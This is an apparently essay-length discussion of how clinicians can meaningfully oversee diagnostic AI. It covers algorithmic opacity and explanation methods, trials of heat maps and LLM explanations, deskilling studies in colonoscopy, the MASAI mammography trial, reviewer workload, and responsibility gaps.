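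Performance measures can also discourage overrides. Penda compared clinicians with their colleagues, which got them to take alerts seriously, but every unresolved red alert counted against a clinician, even one she was right to reject. Reviewers could measure performance more fairly by examining a sample of accepted and rejected advice, ideally without knowing what the software had recommended.

Clinicians need an algorithm's output while they can still change course easily. Penda considered running the assistant when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it, so Penda moved the check to when the clinician finished each part of the record. The same awkwardness could keep a clinician from overriding the software after she has told the patient its diagnosis.

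The screen should also offer more than "accept" and "reject". When a clinician disagrees with the software, the sensible next step is often to repeat the scan, correct the input or consult a colleague. If she can request any of these with one click, she has less reason to go along with an output she doubts. The hospital should keep a record of her reasons for disagreeing. If several clinicians report that the software misreads scans from the same machine, the hospital can fix the problem for every patient scanned on it, including those whose clinicians noticed nothing wrong.

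## Does the overseer need to understand the algorithm?

Most good reasons for overriding an algorithm depend on knowing something about it, such as which data it reads or which patients its developers tested it on. Yet many diagnostic algorithms are opaque, meaning that their users cannot follow the route from input to output. Van de Sande and colleagues made knowledge of the system a condition of oversight. If that means following the route, nobody can oversee an opaque algorithm. But "understanding an algorithm" can mean three different things:

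- Knowing how the model computes. An engineer can describe every layer of an image network and still be unable to say why one scan scored 0.82.
- Knowing why it gave this output, that is, which features of this patient's scan or record produced the score.
- Knowing how well it performs and where it fails: how often it is wrong, in which patients and with which equipment.

A radiologist who has spent a year using a program that detects lung clots may know that it misses small clots in the outer arteries, although she doesn't know how it works.

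*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) lists three sources of opacity, taken from the researcher Jenna Burrell: companies keep their code secret, users lack technical training, and the models themselves are too complex for anyone to follow. A hospital can reduce secrecy through its purchasing contracts and teach its staff the technical basics, but the models will still be too complex for even their developers to follow.

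### The argument from opacity

The case against opaque algorithms runs as follows:

1. A clinician may act on a diagnosis only if she can justify it.
2. She cannot justify an algorithm's output unless she can say why the algorithm produced it.
3. Nobody can say why an opaque algorithm produced its output.
4. So she may not act on the output of an opaque algorithm.

If the argument is sound, meaningful oversight is impossible too, because a clinician who cannot judge an output can only accept or reject it blindly.

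*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) defends a moderate version with an invented but plausible case. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department tired, unwell and mildly confused. Triage software rates her risk of sepsis as low, so staff see other patients first, and hours later she goes into septic shock. She was taking a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, and the model relied heavily on a fast pulse as a sign of sepsis. The clinicians cannot find out why the software gave so little weight to her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the model works.

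Ibrahim and Hudson conclude that opaque systems should be presumed unacceptable in high-risk care, where they would foreseeably prevent clinicians from explaining a harmful decision. They accept opacity in software that predicts missed appointments. In their view, a meaningful explanation must give the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the model's known limits for patients like the one being diagnosed.

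In their example, the model's known limits would have been the most useful information for the triage staff. A warning that the model underestimates risk in people on beta-blockers would have given them reason to distrust the score before the woman came to harm, without explaining the computation. A display showing that her normal pulse had lowered the score might also have helped, but only if someone connected her pulse with her beta-blockers.

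### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Few people in this debate reject the first premise. Durán and Jongsma accept that before giving a treatment, a physician needs reliable knowledge that it is likely to help. The dispute is about the second premise, that knowing why an output arose is the only way to justify it.

The philosopher Alex John London challenged that premise in 2019. According to *Putting explainable AI in context*, he argues that accuracy reduces or removes the need for explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilize mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. Evidence that these drugs work justifies prescribing them. Treatments based on plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as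 much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that preferring a less accurate algorithm because people can understand it harms patients' health.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes the Validation View, which holds that a clinician is justified in using an algorithm's output if the algorithm has passed the tests that medicine sets for drugs and devices. The rival Explanation View requires an account of why each output arose. Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that clinicians share with patients, which leaves room for clinicians to rely on validation alone for other decisions.

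The comparison with drugs is good, but it supports stricter testing than London's critics sometimes assume. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas the Epic Sepsis Model performed much worse at Michigan than its maker had reported. A doctor can also monitor whether a drug is helping and stop it if it isn't, but a patient whom software has wrongly cleared of cancer may show no sign of the mistake for a year.

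London also points out that clinicians' own judgment is often opaque, since an expert who recognizes a lesion at a glance may be unable to say how. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* accepts this but denies that the two kinds of opacity are equivalent in diagnosis, partly because a colleague can be questioned and has to answer for the report. That difference is real, but it better supports having someone who can answer questions about the software than requiring every clinician to understand its workings.

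Testing has to cover the question a model will be used to answer, as one of London's examples shows. A model of pneumonia deaths ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have sent home asthma patients who needed it. Critics take the case as proof that people must be able to interpret a model. London replies that the model correctly predicted who dies under current care, and that the mistake would lie in using it to answer a different question. Somebody did have to inspect what the model had learned to spot the danger, but that was a job for its developers. A clinician needs to know which question the developers tested it on.

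### Reliable in general, wrong about this patient

Durán and Jongsma develop the reply into a more explicit theory, computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a physician is justified in believing an algorithm's result if it comes from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is software that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may believe the dose is right because the software is reliable, and they can establish its reliability without examining its inner workings. They can compare its results with known answers and real measurements, test whether the results hold when the model's assumptions change, review its record in use, and ask experts to judge it. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, adds that the theory allows for occasional errors.

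Under the theory, evidence that a system is reliable at one hospital is not enough to justify trusting it at another. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer-treatment software, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

They also distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One physician gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another, also to be safe, waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. The output supports either course, so the clinician still has to weigh the harms.

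Grote and Berens raised a harder problem in 2020. An algorithm's reliability is measured over many cases, but the clinician has to decide about one patient. When she disagrees with an opaque algorithm, she can't examine the reasons for its output. Its stated confidence may not be comparable to hers either, since complex models tend to be overconfident. She therefore has little basis for choosing whether to keep her view or defer. Deferring is also safer for her, as it was for the endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule, and Grote and Berens fear that this pushes clinicians towards defensive decisions.

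A clinician can know when to disagree with an algorithm without an explanation of any single output, if she knows its performance in enough detail. Suppose an algorithm is right about 95% of patients overall. It is right about 98% of the nine-tenths who resemble the people in its training data, and about 68% of the rest. The clinician is right about 85% in both groups. If she knows only the overall figure, her best policy is to defer every time, and 950 of 1,000 patients get the right diagnosis. If she knows the breakdown and can tell which group a patient belongs to, she can defer for the 900 and use her own judgment for the 100. Then 882 patients in the first group and 85 in the second get the right diagnosis, for a total of 967.

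The breakdown doesn't help her catch the 18 errors among the 900 ordinary patients, though. For that, she needs information that distinguishes one case from another, which explanations are supposed to provide.

### How explanations are made

Developers usually add explanations to an opaque model after training it. For images, they commonly use a heat map, a colored overlay showing which regions most influenced the model's score. They can make one by covering small patches of the image in turn and measuring how much the score changes, or by calculating from the network's internal values how sensitive the score is to each region.

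For patient records, the usual explanation is a set of feature weights. One method, SHAP, takes the difference between a patient's score and the model's average output and divides it among the inputs, by adding them in different orders and averaging the effect of each. If the average sepsis risk is 7% and the patient's score is 22%, the screen might show lactate +9, pulse +8, age +3 and temperature −5, which add up to the 15-point difference. Another, LIME, makes many small changes to the patient's data, records the outputs, and fits a simple formula to them. Ibrahim and Hudson warn that such approximations can be unstable or unfaithful to the model, and that people can manipulate them. Even an accurate weight describes the model rather than the disease, and *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* stresses that neither method establishes a cause.

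Holm describes another gap in heat maps, which show where the model was sensitive but not what mattered there. A red patch over the lower lung leaves the clinician to infer the reason, and people tend to settle on whatever they themselves find significant. A radiologist who sees pneumonia under the patch will probably assume that the model responded to the pneumonia.

Durán and Jongsma object more generally that the program that draws the heat map is another algorithm, which the clinician understands no better than the diagnostic one. If she can trust it without knowing how it works, she could have trusted the diagnostic algorithm on the same terms. Holm answers that simplified models can still explain. The ideal gas law is not exactly true of any gas, yet it helps people understand how gases behave. But physicists know from measurement where the gas law is inaccurate, and an explanation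 method deserves the same trust once someone has measured when its explanations are wrong.

An LLM writes its explanation the same way it writes its diagnosis, by predicting one small piece of text at a time from everything before it. If it names the diagnosis first and gives its reasons afterwards, the reasons cannot have produced the diagnosis. If it writes the reasons first, they can affect the diagnosis, because the model predicts it from text that includes them. But the written reasons still need not mention everything that mattered. For example, an LLM might change its diagnosis when a researcher changes the patient's sex, yet cite only the heart tracing each time. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges earlier findings that such explanations can be unfaithful to the model's decision.

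An unfaithful reason, one that doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, can still be useful. If the LLM writes that the scan shows a clot in an artery of the right lung, the radiologist can look at that artery and see whether the clot is there. She can't check whether the model relied on the clot, so the written reason is more useful to her as a claim about the patient than as a report on the computation.

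### Heat maps and a biased model

In the best-known test of heat maps, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. Participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw heat maps.

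| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, heat map | −9.1 points |

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how a heat map from such a model highlighted the bones instead of the lungs. The heat maps should have made the bias easy to see, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. At the time, the FDA was asking developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it.

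The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment rules out a full recovery but not a useful partial one. It also shows that a faithful explanation is not enough. The heat maps correctly highlighted the bones, but a clinician still had to realize that bone density is a sign of age and that the model was using age as a shortcut. An engineer checking hundreds of these images would probably have noticed the pattern, so heat maps are more promising for developers and auditors than for a busy doctor looking at one X-ray.

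Other kinds of explanation may do better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Several linked better decisions to explanations that show similar past cases or name recognizable clinical features. Heat maps and other methods that mark the image regions that influenced the software's output more often improved clinicians' opinion of the software, but their effects on decisions were unclear. Ud Din and colleagues call this evidence methodologically fragile. They excluded 90 papers at the last stage of screening because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

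### Radiologists with three kinds of LLM answer

Spitzer and colleagues tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists in late 2025. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, typing each diagnosis in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an old model by then. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers kept the model's mistakes in the output they showed.

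| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

In the last column, the lower figure in each range is for wrong diagnoses with correct explanations, and the higher figure is for wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations. The step-by-step format produced no wrong diagnoses with correct explanations.

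The ranked list was the most dangerous format. Physicians usually kept the first diagnosis even when it was wrong, and in three of the seven cases where this happened, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Physicians learn to think in differential diagnoses, so a list should have encouraged them to consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from considering others. However, the errors occurred in different cases for each format, so the difficulty of those cases may explain some of the gap between formats.

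Step-by-step reasons produced the largest gain in accuracy, and Spitzer and colleagues say they helped radiologists catch errors. They did help compared with the ranked list, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often as they did with the single answer. Part of the gain must come from the model, which got one more case in 20 right when it reasoned step by step. That extra case probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because the format kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct.

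A stricter check kept only the cases in which the model's output was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy was then 94% with step-by-step reasons, 96% with the list, 90% with the single answer and 78% without AI, and the advantage of step-by-step reasons was no longer significant. With accuracy that high, the model must have been right in nearly all of the remaining cases, so the check provides little evidence about catching errors.

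Another result suggests that the radiologists were not checking the reasoning. When the step-by-step diagnosis was right, they followed it in 91% of readings if the reasons were also right, and in 94% if the reasons were wrong. If they had been checking the steps, they would probably have followed the diagnosis less often when the reasons were wrong.

The radiologists rejected about 70% of the model's wrong step-by-step diagnoses, but they often replaced them with other wrong diagnoses. The model alone was 80% accurate, which was better than any group of radiologists, and this group followed at least 91% of its right answers. They can therefore have corrected at most about 37% of its errors.

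### What the hospital has to supply

Clinicians can oversee an algorithm without knowing how it computes. The second premise of the argument from opacity is false, because evidence about performance can justify relying on an output. The knowledge condition mainly requires clinicians to know how well the algorithm performs and where it fails. They cannot identify every error from this knowledge alone, so they also need findings in the individual case that they can check themselves. A plausible account of the model's reasoning cannot replace either, and the experiments with heat maps and ranked lists show that such an account may give little protection.

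A single clinician sees too few patients to produce this knowledge. *Putting explainable AI in context* calls for "institutional explanations", and a hospital could begin with these:

- The question the developers tested the software on, and the data it reads. Triage staff should know, for example, whether the software takes a patient's medicines into account.
- Error rates from the hospital's own patients, at the threshold it uses, broken down by the groups in which performance might differ.
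- A short list of known failures, such as low sepsis scores in people on beta-blockers, with a named person who can answer questions about them.
- Warnings on individual cases when an input is missing, the patient falls outside the tested population, or the software's confidence is low.
- Evidence she can inspect, such as a mark on the scan or the test result behind a claim.

Much of this is ordinary quality control. *An Exploratory Study*, a small test of LLMs on urology images, likewise recommends validation in the intended population, planned tests in subgroups and continued monitoring. There is little evidence on whether clinicians correct more errors once they have such information. The closest test is the traffic-light trial with ChatGPT, in which the researchers planted the errors.

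The purchasing contract should require the vendor to disclose the inputs, the test population and every change to the model. After an update, the error rates and the list of known failures may no longer be right, so a clinician who relies on what she learned about the old version could trust the new one in cases where it fails.

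## Time, workload and the loss of diagnostic skill

A clinician who knows where an algorithm fails can still miss its errors if she has one minute per case, or if every output she checked that week was correct. In daily work, clinicians review longer lists of cases than in experiments, with fewer errors to find, and they do so for years. Review that protects patients in a trial may therefore fail to protect them in practice, even with the same clinicians and software.

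### Five hours to meet two errors

Suppose software produces 100 diagnoses a day for one clinician to review, and 2% of them are wrong. To check one properly, she opens the scan or the record and forms her own view, which takes three minutes. She spends 300 minutes, or five hours, and meets two errors. She probably won't catch both. In general, the checking time per corrected error is

t ÷ (e × c),

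where t is the time per check, e is the software's error rate and c is the correction rate. If c is 0.4, each correction takes 375 minutes, or more than six hours.

Better software makes the review look less worthwhile. If the vendor cuts the error rate to 0.5%, checking still takes the clinician five hours a day, but she encounters an error only every second day and makes one correction for every 25 hours of checking. Patients are safer, because the errors that get past her fall from 1.2 a day to 0.3. But a manager who sees five hours of work a day and one correction a week will be tempted to cut the hours. Spending 25 hours to correct one error is reasonable if the error is a missed cancer, but not if it is a mislabeled wart.

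Proper checking uses up much of the time that the software is supposed to save. If a clinician has 100 outputs a day to check and would have needed five minutes to make each diagnosis herself, three-minute checks save her 200 minutes. A business case that assumed one-minute checks would have projected a saving of 400 minutes, and she can save the other 200 only by checking less. AHRQ observes that the tools are meant to lighten clinicians' work, and that clinicians may have to review less carefully to get that benefit. Lack of time can lead them to do so without any instruction, since a clinician with two free hours for 100 outputs has 72 seconds for each.

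### Why people miss rare errors more often

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, declines with time on a task. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they began to miss more of them within half an hour. Sánchez also attributes lapses in vigilance to fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. People also monitor a system less closely when it is highly reliable, according to AHRQ, so they may miss the few errors it makes.

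Even people who are not tired miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and require stronger evidence before they report a find.

This is partly a reasonable response to experience. Suppose a clinician feels uneasy about 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. In an experiment where half the outputs are wrong, her unease is justified 86% of the time. In a clinic where 2% are wrong, it is justified 11% of the time. After a few months in the clinic, she will have learned to ignore it, and her correction rate will have fallen even though her eyesight and knowledge are the same. Correction rates could therefore be lower in clinics than in experiments with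 planted errors.

Screening radiologists face this problem even without software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes their work as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Cancers that the software misses are rarer still.

### Losing a skill, never learning it and giving it up

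Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability through reliance on software. Unlike automation bias, which occurs while the software is in use, deskilling shows when the clinician works without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, attributes the loss to reduced independent practice.

A trainee who has always worked with the software may never learn to diagnose without it. A before-and-after comparison cannot detect this, because she had no unaided ability to lose. A hospital would have to compare her with colleagues who trained without the software. AHRQ mentions a psychological finding that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. AHRQ applies this to clinical notes, but the finding also suggests that a trainee who reads the software's diagnoses will learn less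 from each case than one who makes her own.

Doctors also give up skills that patients no longer need, such as tasting urine to detect diabetes. In a journal letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a milder change that they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practice that part less and attend to the rest. For example, if software marks polyps, a doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the folds of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the software is absent or wrong.

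### Colonoscopists in Poland

The letter responded to the best-known study of deskilling in medicine. Colonoscopists look for and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A colonoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with unassisted examinations from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, while doctors got used to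 the software. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Unaided detection fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

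The researchers did not randomize the order of the two periods, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by itself. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean is another possible explanation. The centres that began with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if some of those high rates were due to luck.

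The results with the software switched on are also hard to explain by deskilling alone. In pooled randomized trials, such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If nothing else had changed in Poland, the doctors should have found adenomas in about 36% of patients on days with the software. They found them in 25.3%, below their old unaided rate, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Either the software did very little in these centres, or something lowered detection on days with and without it. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. Deskilling could also explain the results if the software made up for only part of the doctors' lost attention. The data are not enough to separate these explanations.

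Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors still performed 648 unaided examinations in the second period, at most about a fifth fewer than before. A change in how they searched is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the software was on, and that habit could carry over to days when it was off. In their reply to letters, they call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

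### Did later studies find the same?

The main study to dispute the finding came from Norway in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory confirmation.

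| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the results were adjusted for differences between the patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before.

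This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result. The inexperienced doctors began the last phase well over a year after the first on average, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

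The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without the software, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, it is more like a habit than a lost ability, but that would be of little help to a hospital that plans to keep the software. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026) in which unaided detection held steady after the software was introduced, but the doctors also gained three years of experience, which makes the result hard to interpret.

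*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes the studies as inconsistent, which is fair. Nearly all of them concern a single task, and none shows what happens to a physician's ability to work out a diagnosis after five years with a language model. They also provide little evidence about trainees who start with the software, because even Norway's inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies first.

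### The surgeons' reply

Surgeons have lost skills before, apparently without lasting harm. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, the technology has advanced so far that they no longer need to.

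Chehade relies on memory rather than complication rates, but even if he is right, overseeing diagnostic software differs from the surgical case. Open surgery was a fallback for when the new method failed, and surgeons needed it less as the new method improved. A clinician who oversees diagnostic software needs her old skill for the oversight itself, because she has to be able to find polyps to notice when the software misses one. If her unaided detection declines, she will probably also miss more of the polyps that the software fails to mark, and better software does not restore her ability to catch the errors that remain.

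A hospital can let a diagnostic skill go if someone can still detect a wrong output by other means. A doctor who cannot taste sugar in urine, for example, can check a doubtful glucose result by sending a second sample to another laboratory. So before letting a skill go, a hospital should ask how anyone would discover a wrong output without it. Not every clinician has to keep the skill, since a few experts who regularly diagnose without the software could audit it for everyone else. Some people instead see declining skill as a reason to take clinicians out of the decision.

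### The MASAI trial

Clinicians who cannot check everything carefully can focus on the cases most likely to show disease. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, tested a way of doing this. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

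The readers saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers were supposed to look at the images first and turn the marks on at the end. Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading without AI.

The trial's results appeared in three papers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reported on safety in the first 80,000 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covered the cancers detected and the workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

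| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue and might never have caused harm, but none were of the lowest grade.

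Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) both report that 12% fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The study showed, as intended, that these cancers did not become more than 20% more common, but it did not show that they became rarer.

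Figures from the first 80,000 women show how so few readings could be enough. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 mammograms an hour.

| Risk score | Mammograms per cancer found | Radiologist time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 5,000 | 100 hours |
| 8 or 9 | 212 | about 4 hours |
| 10 (read twice) | 14 | about half an hour |

About three-quarters of the women scored 1 to 7. A second radiologist would have spent around 600 hours checking their mammograms for cancers the first had missed. These times are rough estimates because the researchers counted readings, not hours, and a suspicious mammogram takes longer to read than a clear one.

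In the trial, Hernström and colleagues also told readers how likely cancer was, to create a "beneficial bias". Readers should raise fewer false alarms when they expect almost no cancers and miss fewer cancers when they expect many. But they will probably be least alert when the software has given a cancer a low score, which is when its error most needs correcting. An analysis of interval cancers by risk score would show how large this problem is. Overall, the gain among high-scoring cases seems to have outweighed it.

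The software flagged about 1% of mammograms as extra high risk, with instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists still used their own judgment and recalled only 39% of them.

Budzyń and colleagues raise a problem with trials of this kind. If using the software makes doctors less attentive when they work without it, the control group does worse than it would have in ordinary care, and the software looks better than it is. This could have happened in MASAI, where the same 16 radiologists read for both groups. But they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI, about the same rate as the local programme before the trial. If their unaided reading got worse over those 20 months, the effect was too small to see.

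Other hospitals may not get the same results, because the trial used one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced readers. Only readers with more than two years' experience could read alone. Lång and colleagues warn that people could rely more on the software once they consider it safe. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University.

A risk score can also mean something different after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in the MASAI trial gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening in a Norwegian programme, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. After each update, a programme should check how many women, and how many cancers, fall above and below the score threshold. It also needs people who can read mammograms without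 the software, since it failed to process 342 of them in the MASAI trial.

### Keeping skill and attention

Risk-based reading has the best evidence of the measures for protecting clinicians' attention, but MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the single reading together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Risk-based reading also requires a score that reliably separates risky cases from safe ones, and a language model's written diagnosis may not provide one.

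Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular work or simulation with the software turned off, and in another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend the same for trainees. Neither letter offers trial evidence. The Polish doctors already worked without the software on many days, and if their unaided detection really fell, those days did not prevent it. Doctors may therefore need feedback on what they missed in unaided sessions, which an ordinary working day rarely provides.

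Such sessions also help measure performance. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. This would reveal a decline across a department but rarely in one doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, an auditor would need about 820 examinations from the same doctor before the change and 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first period.

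Seeded test cases are old cases with known answers, mixed into the daily list with a wrong output attached. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto luggage scans. Two seeded cases a day would take our clinician six minutes and double the number of errors she sees. After 20 working days, the hospital could estimate her correction rate to within about 15 percentage points. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of images with frequent targets, combined with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. There is little evidence from clinics. The hospital must also make sure that no seeded result reaches a patient's record.

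Only indirect evidence supports workload caps. The pathology experts who worked against a countdown made larger errors when the software misled them. If Osmani is right about Poland, the extra patients also explain some of the fall in detection there. A hospital can work out a cap from its own checking times. A reviewer who takes three minutes per output and has four hours a day for checking can check 80 outputs. If the software produces 100 a day, the hospital has to find another reviewer or decide openly which 20 will get less than a full check.

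## Who is accountable for a wrong diagnosis

When a hospital decides that 20 of the software's 100 daily outputs will get less than a full check, it accepts that a few more errors will reach patients. If one of those errors is a missed cancer, the patient will want to know what went wrong, whose fault it was and who will pay for the care she now needs. The vendor that trained the software, the manager who set the schedule and the radiologist who had only a minute to spend on the report before signing it may all have contributed.

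### Cause, blame, duty and compensation

"Responsible" can describe four different relations to a harm:

- Causing it. Software that marks nothing on a scan may be part of the reason nobody treats a tumour, and so may a blurred image.
- Being to blame for it. This takes a person who did something wrong and could have done otherwise.
- Having the job of preventing it. A hospital's safety officer has this job for every patient, including those she never meets.
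- Owing compensation for it. An employer or insurer often pays for a mistake that someone else made.

A radiologist who misses a tumour that none of her colleagues could have seen contributes to the delay in diagnosis, but she is not to blame for it. Her hospital may still owe the patient an explanation. Accountability means having to explain a decision, answer for it and bear its consequences. It usually comes with a role, whether or not anyone did wrong.

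Software can cause harm, but it can't be fired or pay damages. Blame, duty and liability for compensation always fall on people and organizations, and the dispute is over which ones.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for blame. The idea comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), who starts with ordinary machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, so whoever operates it by the manual can predict it and takes over control from the maker. If a candle sets fire to a house during normal use, the person who lit it is at fault. If the candle explodes, the maker is. Machines that learn upset this arrangement, because nobody can list in advance everything they will do. Applied to diagnosis, the argument runs as follows:

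1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had control over what led to it and knew the facts that mattered.
2. The developer controls the design of a learning algorithm but cannot know what it will return for a particular patient.
3. The clinician knows the patient but has no control over how the algorithm turns the patient's data into a diagnosis.
4. Nobody else has both the control and the knowledge.
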